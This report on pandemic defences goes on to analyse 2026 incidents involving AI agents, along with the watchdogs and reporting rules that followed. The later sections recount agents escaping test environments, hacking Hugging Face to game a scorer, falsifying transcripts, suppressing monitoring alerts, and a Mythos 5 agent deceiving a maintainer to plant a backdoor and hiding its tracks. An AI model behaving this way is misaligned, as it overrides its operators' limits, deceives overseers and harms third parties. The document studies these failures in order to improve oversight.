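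Sequencing hospital patients' samples can identify an infection that standard tests miss. But it is less sensitive than PCR, and *Unveiling pathogens and contaminants* concludes that it can't replace PCR for detecting viruses. The two methods work best together, with sequencing to discover a new pathogen and cheap PCR tests to track it.

The US National Wastewater Surveillance System cost about $500 million between 2021 and 2024. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues put its coverage at 47% of the population in one chapter and at 42% in a finding that cites more recent government data. At 47%, that is roughly $3 per person covered over the whole period. The system still relies mainly on PCR, and metagenomic sequencing costs much more. The CASPER sites are a start, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want metagenomic sequencing at every US site within five years, which is a long time at the current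 pace of AI. The country is also in a weaker position than before, because the federal government withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health in 2025 and courts have restored only part of it.

Sewage also contains human DNA. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would require laboratories to remove human sequences and would bar police and insurers from using the data unless a law expressly allowed it. These rules also have practical value, because a town can refuse to take part if its residents think the government is spying on them.

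### Tracing the source

Attribution helps governments decide whether they face a natural outbreak, an accident or an attack that may be repeated. It is also a form of avoidance, in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, because an attacker who expects to be caught may not try. Attribution has a poor record. Investigators took seven years to name a suspect for the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, and scientists still dispute the origin of Covid-19.

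Laboratories have characteristic ways of joining pieces of DNA, which machine learning can use to identify where an engineered sequence was made. In a 2020 contest, a system identified the correct laboratory for 81.9% of engineered plasmids, small rings of DNA that researchers use routinely. But it could choose only among laboratories whose work was in its training data. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are largely absent from the public collections, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues estimate that a useful database would need to be 10 to 100 times larger. An attacker might also learn to disguise their methods or imitate another laboratory's.

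FELIX, a US intelligence research programme, has shown that software can detect signs of genetic engineering, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to fund it as a permanent service. Even a good match would be only one piece of evidence. Investigators also need a reliable account of how the outbreak spread and early samples, which doctors need at the same time to treat patients. A wrong accusation between nuclear powers could do more harm than the outbreak, so it seems sensible to use these tools mainly to narrow the search.

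### Bringing each case below one infection

Responders can contain an outbreak without knowing who started it, provided they cut transmission until each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If each case would otherwise infect three others, halving transmission still leaves 1.5 new infections per case and the outbreak keeps growing, while a 70% cut leaves 0.9 and it shrinks.

| Cut in transmission | Infections caused by each case | New cases in the tenth round, starting from 100 |
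|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.9 million |
| 50% | 1.5 | 5,800 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 35 |

If each case infects three others, an outbreak shrinks once measures prevent more than two-thirds of infections, since 3 × ⅓ = 1. Several measures can achieve this together. If masks prevent 40% of infections and cleaner air prevents half of the rest, each case infects 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 others.

**Protective equipment.** The largest randomised trial of masks took place in 600 villages in Bangladesh during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) reports that free masks and promotion raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42% of people. Confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9% overall, and by 11% in villages that received surgical masks. The trial measured the effect of persuading some people to wear loose masks, which is much smaller than the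 effect of everyone wearing a good one, but a government would also have to rely on persuasion.

Respirators seal against the face and protect far better. US workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted one removes 90% of what the wearer would otherwise inhale. If infections fall in proportion to the amount inhaled, people who wear respirators for 80% of their exposure cut transmission by 72%, enough to shrink the outbreak in the example. If they wear them for only half of their exposure, transmission falls by 45% and each infected person still infects an average of 1.65 others.

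A disposable respirator costs about a dollar, and a reusable rubber one about $30. Giving 50 million essential workers one reusable respirator each would cost about $1.5 billion, compared with $5 billion for a new disposable one every day for 100 days. Workers can put on equipment they already have within minutes, but factories may need months to expand production, and hospitals faced shortages during Covid-19. The United States keeps a national stockpile, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that this isn't enough without domestic and allied production, reusable equipment and someone to replace stock before it expires.

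**Cleaner air.** Filters trap airborne particles, and germicidal ultraviolet light damages microbes' genetic material so they can't reproduce. Conventional lamps shine across the room above people's heads because their light can harm skin and eyes. *Far-UVC* has a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates living tissue, so it may be safe to shine on people. However, evidence on long-term exposure is limited, and the lamps produce some ozone.

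Far-UVC cut live airborne bacteria by 98.4% in a room-sized test chamber (Eadie and colleagues, *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, 2022). The evidence from real buildings is much weaker. When Shoubridge and colleagues tested ultraviolet units in four Australian care homes, respiratory infections were 9% less frequent with the units, a difference that could be due to chance (*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care for Older Adults*, 2025). The best-known figures for filters come from a study of 169 primary schools in the US state of Georgia. Schools that had improved both ventilation and filtration had 48% fewer Covid-19 cases than schools that had done neither (Gettings and colleagues, *Mask Use and Ventilation Improvements to Reduce COVID-19 Incidence in Elementary Schools*, 2021). That study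 wasn't randomised, so the schools with better air may also have been more careful in other ways.

The chamber and care-home results differ partly because people also infect each other in rooms without lamps. If 60% of infections happen in buildings with air cleaning, and the cleaning prevents 80% of those, total transmission falls by 48%. Each case in the example would still infect an average of 1.56 others.

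A portable filter for a classroom costs a few hundred dollars and works as soon as someone plugs it in. Far-UVC lamps cost from several hundred to a few thousand dollars each and usually need an electrician, so fitting out a country's public buildings would take years. Hospitals use far-UVC lamps and high-grade filters in some rooms, but most schools and offices have neither. The primary recommendations in the report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues include protective equipment, tests, drugs and vaccines, but not air cleaning. This looks like a mistake, given the report's emphasis on defences that don't depend on identifying the pathogen.

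### Vaccines and drugs in 100 days

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that countermeasures can be developed rapidly. Chinese scientists made the virus's genome public on 10 January 2020, and developers had candidate vaccines within days. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine had an efficacy of 95% in a trial of about 43,000 people, in which eight vaccinated participants fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 162 who got a placebo. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 11 December, 336 days after the genome was made public. Making enough for everyone took months longer, and the US programme to speed up development and production cost more than $10 billion.

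CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time from identifying a new pathogen to having a vaccine to about 100 days. Even that would be too late unless other measures slowed the spread. If infections doubled every four days, one infection would double 25 times in 100 days, becoming about 33 million. If respirators, cleaner air and other measures stretched the doubling time to 20 days, one infection would become only 32 in that time.

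AI should shorten the design stage further. Kaelber reports that the share of designed proteins that bind to their target rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to half in 2025. But design took only days in 2020, so most of the remaining time goes to trials and manufacturing.

Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested Covid-19 treatments in ordinary hospitals, took a median of eight days to get approval to enrol patients, compared with 115 days across European countries. It found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut the death rate among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%. In the United States, less than 1% of hospitalised Covid-19 patients were in randomised trials at the peak of the crisis. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose that hospitals with more than 100 beds keep a permanent trials office, with contracts agreed in advance. This would be expensive, but the offices could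 run trials for other diseases between emergencies.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a manufacturing reserve modelled on the commercial aircraft reserve that the US military has called on three times since 1951. Companies would commit perhaps 10% of their laboratory and production capacity to the government in an emergency, in exchange for guaranteed business in normal times. The model is promising, but a drug factory may need weeks to switch products, whereas an airliner can carry soldiers without modification. Emergency response teams, which they compare to a national biological fire department, would work with the same companies.

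None of this exists at the necessary scale. The US health department began cancelling nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines in August 2025, although the government gave CEPI $50 million in 2026 for work on a species of Ebola virus. The supply of basic drugs is also a weakness. China supplies 99% of US imports of prednisone, a steroid similar to dexamethasone. The resilience chapter therefore recommends moving some production to the United States or allied countries, which would make many drugs more expensive.

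### How an outbreak could get past these defences

Counting sick patients would not give early warning of a disease that spreads for a long time before anyone feels ill. Polio is a naturally occurring example. In 2022 one young adult in New York State was paralysed, and laboratories then found poliovirus in the sewage of several communities. *Non-detection of emerging and re-emerging pathogens in wastewater surveillance* assumes about 2,000 infections among unvaccinated people for each case of paralysis, so there may have been a couple of thousand undetected infections. Sewage testing showed how far the virus had spread, but only after a hospital had raised the alarm. Metagenomic monitoring could detect such a pathogen earlier if enough of it reaches sewage, and air filters can reduce spread from people who don't know they are infected.

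Attackers could also release a pathogen in several places at once. Ten equal releases start the outbreak with ten times as many infections, which at a four-day doubling time gives defenders 13 fewer days, half the gain from the better monitoring in the example. Regions hit at the same time also can't lend each other staff and equipment, a problem utilities also have when they all lose the same AI model. More releases create more chances to detect the outbreak, but only in places with monitoring.

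Public cooperation is harder to plan for. In the Bangladesh trial, more than half the people didn't wear a mask despite being offered free ones and actively encouraged to use them. It is unclear whether a deliberate attack would make people more distrustful or, out of fear, more careful. Air cleaning has an advantage here because it needs the cooperation of a building's owner, not of everyone who enters.

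Covid-19 is the best reason to doubt that earlier detection would be enough. Chinese authorities reported the outbreak on 31 December 2019, and the United States declared a national emergency 73 days later, so it had much more than 27 days' warning. For several of those weeks, the only authorised US test was a faulty one from the government's disease agency, and rules barred other laboratories from using their own tests on patients. South Korea found its first case on the same day as the United States, but it already had a procedure for authorising tests quickly, and it contained its first outbreak without a national lockdown.

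Sherwood-Randall and colleagues rightly conclude from this that officials need to agree beforehand who decides what, and then practise it. They want regular exercises with published results. Each monitoring system should also have a plan for specific actions, such as more testing at a first signal and distributing respirators at a second. Otherwise officials may spend the extra days debating whether the signal is real. False alarms make this difficult, because a city that has twice distributed respirators unnecessarily may not do so again.

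### Which measures pay for themselves

The case for cleaner air is probably the strongest, because it could also prevent some of the colds and influenza that people catch every winter. Suppose a filter costs $250 a year to buy and run in a classroom of 25 children, and each missed school day costs a parent $100 in lost work. The filter pays for itself if it prevents three missed days a year across the class. It also removes smoke and other pollution. The care-home trial suggests that the benefit may be small in some buildings, so larger trials would be a cheap way to measure it before a country spends billions.

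Wastewater monitoring already tracks influenza, RSV and norovirus, which helps hospitals plan their staffing. It is uncertain whether this benefit covers the cost of monitoring, and Brown University notes that few studies have rigorously examined its cost-effectiveness. The case for permanent clinical trials is stronger, since finding one cheap treatment like dexamethasone can repay years of running costs.

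Attribution software and large stores of respirators are closer to pure insurance. Hospitals can use some of the respirators before they expire, but most of the money is wasted if no epidemic comes. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a large engineered or accidental epidemic is 0.3% a year, so the $1.5 billion supply of reusable respirators would have about a 3% chance of being needed for one if it lasted ten years. To break even, it would have to prevent about $50 billion of damage in such an epidemic. Covid-19 cost the world trillions of dollars, so even a modest effect could justify the purchase. The respirators could also be useful in a natural pandemic.

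## An accident and its investigation: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Defences against AI agents had a real test in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents acted much like human attackers, but the break-in was an accident rather than misuse because no person intended the harm.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must write a working exploit. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one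 another came from those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some got out of the test environment.

### Three weeks of warnings

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
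| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service; they rebuild it, and testing resumes on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests, five and a half hours later |
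| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to the company's account, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. OpenAI took 22 days from the June alert to stop the tests. Its staff had investigated twice by then, but the people in charge of incident response didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

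On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had exposed any of OpenAI's data. Agents breaking into OpenAI's research computers set off the alert two days later, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face. OpenAI staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. When OpenAI got in touch about the credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them.

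OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which models trained to persist faced impossible tasks and received messages from other agents. Perrow's theory of normal accidents makes this explanation less reassuring, because although any particular combination of failures in a complex system is rare, there are so many possible combinations that one is likely to happen eventually.

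### Damage and recovery

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one machine to having administrator access in several parts of the company's systems. They copied four private code repositories and took many credentials. The only customer data they compromised were five datasets containing solutions to hacking tests, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

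Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no tampering with public models or datasets. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It advised users to replace their own access tokens and reported the attack to the police. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

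Hugging Face needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what the attacker had done. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on its own computers and finished in hours instead of days. Hugging Face doesn't regard this as an argument against safeguards, but it advises other defenders to set up a capable model on their own hardware before they need one.

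### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. OpenAI gave the investigators the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the agents' *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

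Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had AI agents search and summarise them, and checked what they could by hand. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that had written it. From this they estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

About 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but went ahead because they expected it to help the other agents.

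The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Stealing answers mattered less, because they had already worked out how to produce the code that proves a task is solved. But they believed the scorer would check how they had got the code. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. If METR is right, keeping the solutions off the internet would not have removed the agents' main motive.

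METR could not establish how this behaviour had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, because these questions were outside the agreed scope. The events of May and the later attack on OpenAI's own computers fell outside the agreed dates. The investigators also couldn't run new experiments on the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.

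The evidence had weaknesses. Agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, while testing ways to deceive the scorer. METR found no large-scale falsification but couldn't rule it out. GPT-5.6 Sol, which summarised the transcripts, had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore probably more reliable than the account of why the agents acted as they did.

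### Comparison with an air accident investigation

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes structured safety arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, along with guidelines for investigating incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates airliner crashes in the United States, works under very different conditions from METR.

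| | NTSB | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A government agency separate from the aviation regulator; it decides what to examine | A non-profit working by agreement with OpenAI, which set the dates and added one of the seven questions |
| Legal powers | Can inspect premises and compel people to hand over documents or testify | None |
| Access to records | Takes charge of the wreckage and flight recorders | Received data that OpenAI extracted, and could ask for more |
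| Publication | Must publish its findings | Free to describe its terms of access; OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |

METR's report states that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, but admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. The NTSB has less reason to worry about this, because an airline can't refuse to let it in.

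The voluntary arrangement was fast, with METR publishing 44 days after the attack ended. A full air accident investigation typically takes a year or more, but METR's August publication is closer to the preliminary report that air accident investigators issue in the first weeks. In July, METR had said that a full investigation of an AI incident, covering root causes and planned fixes, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

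Legal powers would not have solved every problem. Even the NTSB can only recommend changes, and it relies on manufacturers and airlines for technical help. An investigator of AI accidents with a right to every transcript would still have to work out which ones the agents had altered. Flight recorders sit in sealed cases that survive a crash, and AI developers need something similar, such as logs that the agents can't access.

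### What changed afterwards

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was expanding its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. Fortune (2026) reported that under the new procedures, monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI believes that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but this incident is an easy test because the designers have already studied it.

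Then another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. If monitoring detects that a model has got online, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Output also halts if that system goes down.

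In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, the pause was avoidance, since agents that aren't running can't do harm. A longer pause would also have been a capability-modifying intervention, because it would have delayed new models. Cutting off internet access is a defence, because agents may still misbehave but will find it much harder to reach anyone else's computers.

Staff can use the halt system to prevent agents from breaking in somewhere or to respond after they have. It would have done little by itself in July, because the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the agents, and in June staff had decided not to. The rule about false alarms is probably the more important change, because it makes pausing the default when nobody is sure what is happening.

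California's lawsuit is mainly a form of avoidance, because it would be most useful for making developers more careful. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco on 16 November. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and calls the company a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. Bloomberg reports that the European Commission also plans a formal investigation.

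*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and the alerts of June and early July support him. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Bonta also describes the attack as one of "80 known incidents", as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). This helps both sides, because OpenAI should have expected trouble with so many incidents, but it is clearly not the only company to have had some.

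The complaint also draws on OpenAI's disclosures, including its report in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. US law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, partly so that people will speak openly to investigators. AI companies have no equivalent protection, and a company whose disclosures are quoted in court may publish less next time. But complete immunity would remove much of the deterrent that liability provides. Aviation's compromise seems better because courts can still hold a company liable on other evidence.

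### Would Hugging Face's defences hold again?

Hugging Face found the attack because an AI system that sorts its security alerts connected many weak signals. By then the agents already had administrator access, so detection limited the harm but did not prevent it. Replacing the credentials and rebuilding the machines kept the agents from simply coming back. Some limits on access also worked. One agent tried to get further with a single machine's credentials but failed because they carried few rights. Elsewhere the limits were much too loose. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes a single shared credential with full administrator rights.

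Luck also helped limit the damage. The agents were looking for information about a test. Someone with the same access who wanted to do damage could have tried to corrupt models that other companies download. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR identified, also stopped running around the start of 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. The modest damage is therefore weak evidence that these defences would contain a determined attacker.

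More capable agents could be harder to notice because they would fail less often. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered had failed, according to Fortune (2026). Suppose each failed action has a 1 in 5,000 chance of raising an alarm that someone follows up (an invented figure). An attack with 10,000 failures then has an 86% chance of raising at least one such alarm, but an attack with 500 failures has only about a 10% chance. Once someone had noticed the attack, fewer failures would make it easier to investigate, since Hugging Face had to pick out the actions that had worked from thousands that had failed.

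Future agents could also spread faster. The break-in happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day. That would have helped greatly against agents that took 13 hours to spread. If future agents take ten minutes, software will have to cut off access before a person has looked at the alert, and some false alarms will interrupt legitimate users.

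The defences most likely to keep working as agents improve are those that don't rely on anyone noticing the attack. An expired credential is useless however capable the agent is, and an agent that takes over a machine with few access rights gains little. Better agents will still find unknown flaws, so OpenAI recommends independent, overlapping controls. Defenders may not get another mild incident to learn from. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

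## What independent watchdogs can see and do

Watchdogs are bodies independent of an AI developer that test, monitor or investigate its systems and conduct. Most of them need the developer's permission to do this work. METR, for example, could explain what OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face only because OpenAI gave METR's investigators access. Watchdogs can give early warning before a model's release, monitor the model in use, investigate incidents or enforce rules, but few do all four.

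### Four ways to help

The adaptation buffer starts sooner when defenders get early warning. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. A test a few weeks before release leaves little time to prepare for the model itself. But AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so defenders can also use tests of closed models to prepare for what anyone may soon be able to download. Tests during training would give them more notice. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a collection of its work on deceptive models, includes a call for outside assessments of training runs.

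Monitoring limits damage by helping people stop an AI agent sooner after its first harmful action. Developers do nearly all of the monitoring because they hold the records, so watchdogs are mostly limited to checking how well it works. On 2 December, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties monitors rely on to catch misbehaving systems are weakening.

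Investigating an accident can prevent another and sometimes uncovers older ones. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, recorded in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic found them while gathering material for METR.

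Enforcement can extend the buffer if an authority keeps a dangerous model off the market. The prospect of a fine or a ban also gives developers a reason to act on what the other watchdogs find.

### Five arrangements compared

| Watchdog | Access | Legal powers | Funding | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's six staff at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | None | Mainly donations | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
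| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Within a scope agreed with OpenAI | None | Varies, from donations to venture capital | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| AISI | By agreement, often before release | None over developers | UK government | Publishes its own reports, without sensitive details |
| CAISI | By agreement, except for open-weight models | None over developers | US government | Publishes some results |
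| European Commission's AI Office | Can demand information and access to models | The Commission can order changes, restrict sales and impose fines | EU budget | Bound by EU confidentiality rules |

Anthropic announced METR's new access on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It compared the six to resident examiners, whom American regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is somewhat generous, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

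OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) lists its assessors as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire build tools for understanding what happens inside AI models. OpenAI's right to request delays could matter more than its right to redact. If a finding about a dangerous ability came out two months late, defenders with a buffer of four to seven months would lose a quarter to a half of it.

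Embedded staff can see things that visitors miss. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw chains of thought. But the assessment covered only four weeks. METR later had six days at OpenAI to study the Hugging Face attack. Someone stationed there in June might have asked why staff let the test continue after the first alert.

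AISI has no right to see any model before release, and its access can depend on a foreign government. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported in October that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, and had then reversed the decision. AISI writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to "mandate requirements for frontier developers". The same paper mentions an American partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name.

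### The European Commission's new powers

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

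Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. By mid-October the Commission had asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

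Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". A test that was meant to stay offline but went online is hard to place in either category. If the lawyers are right, the strongest watchdog in the table has no authority over the setting where the worst known accidents with AI agents have happened.

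### The White House deadlines

The United States relies on voluntary commitments from AI companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

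The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before anyone knows the standards. That gives the auditors time to learn how each company works, but it also makes it easier for companies to pick a lenient auditor. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to established standards and can be liable if they ignore them. AI auditors will need similar standards and liability before the public can put much trust in their approval.

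### Who must report an incident, and how fast

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. The EU's specific reporting deadlines come from a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
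|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | Much the same incidents | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
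| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

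These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they do little about slow detection. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack the day after discovering it, well within any of the limits, but only after three weeks of misread alerts.

The American definitions also leave out most near misses. Under California's law, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and a catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, because near misses are much more common and often have the same causes. Requiring AI developers to report near misses would produce far more reports for someone to read, but it would give other developers a chance to fix a weakness before anyone was hurt.

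### When AISI's own test went wrong

In July 2026 AISI, one of the most experienced watchdogs, caused an accident while testing the hacking ability of AI models. It measures this ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI was comparing a new range with an older one, using seven models and 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking.

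In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs with its model Claude Mythos 5. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions, most of them taken by a single Mythos 5 agent in one sustained effort.

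That agent attempted a *supply-chain attack*, hiding malicious code in software that the real target may later install. It chose an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and researched the project's maintainers. It then proposed a malicious change and used several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

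One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts. This linked runs that were supposed to be separate, as also happened with OpenAI's agents.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used it to get round restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing its work within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The response was fast, but AISI had no monitoring of the test itself, and the alert came from general security monitoring about three days after the activity began.

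AISI found no resulting harm. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, though a busier one might have approved it, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

AISI gives several reasons for the accident. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet. These mistakes don't fully explain the accident, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

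Some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to advertise powerful models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, since it has no model to sell and had to admit its own mistakes. Its report was also largely voluntary. California's law would probably not have required it, because AISI is not a developer, nobody was hurt, and Mythos 5 deceived a maintainer rather than Anthropic.

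### What AISI changed

AISI told GitHub and the other people affected about the incident, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour. AISI arranged for METR to review the incident.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had made three changes, described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. Monitors watch tests as they run and can flag or block actions outside the task. AISI also designs its tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its instructions, and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

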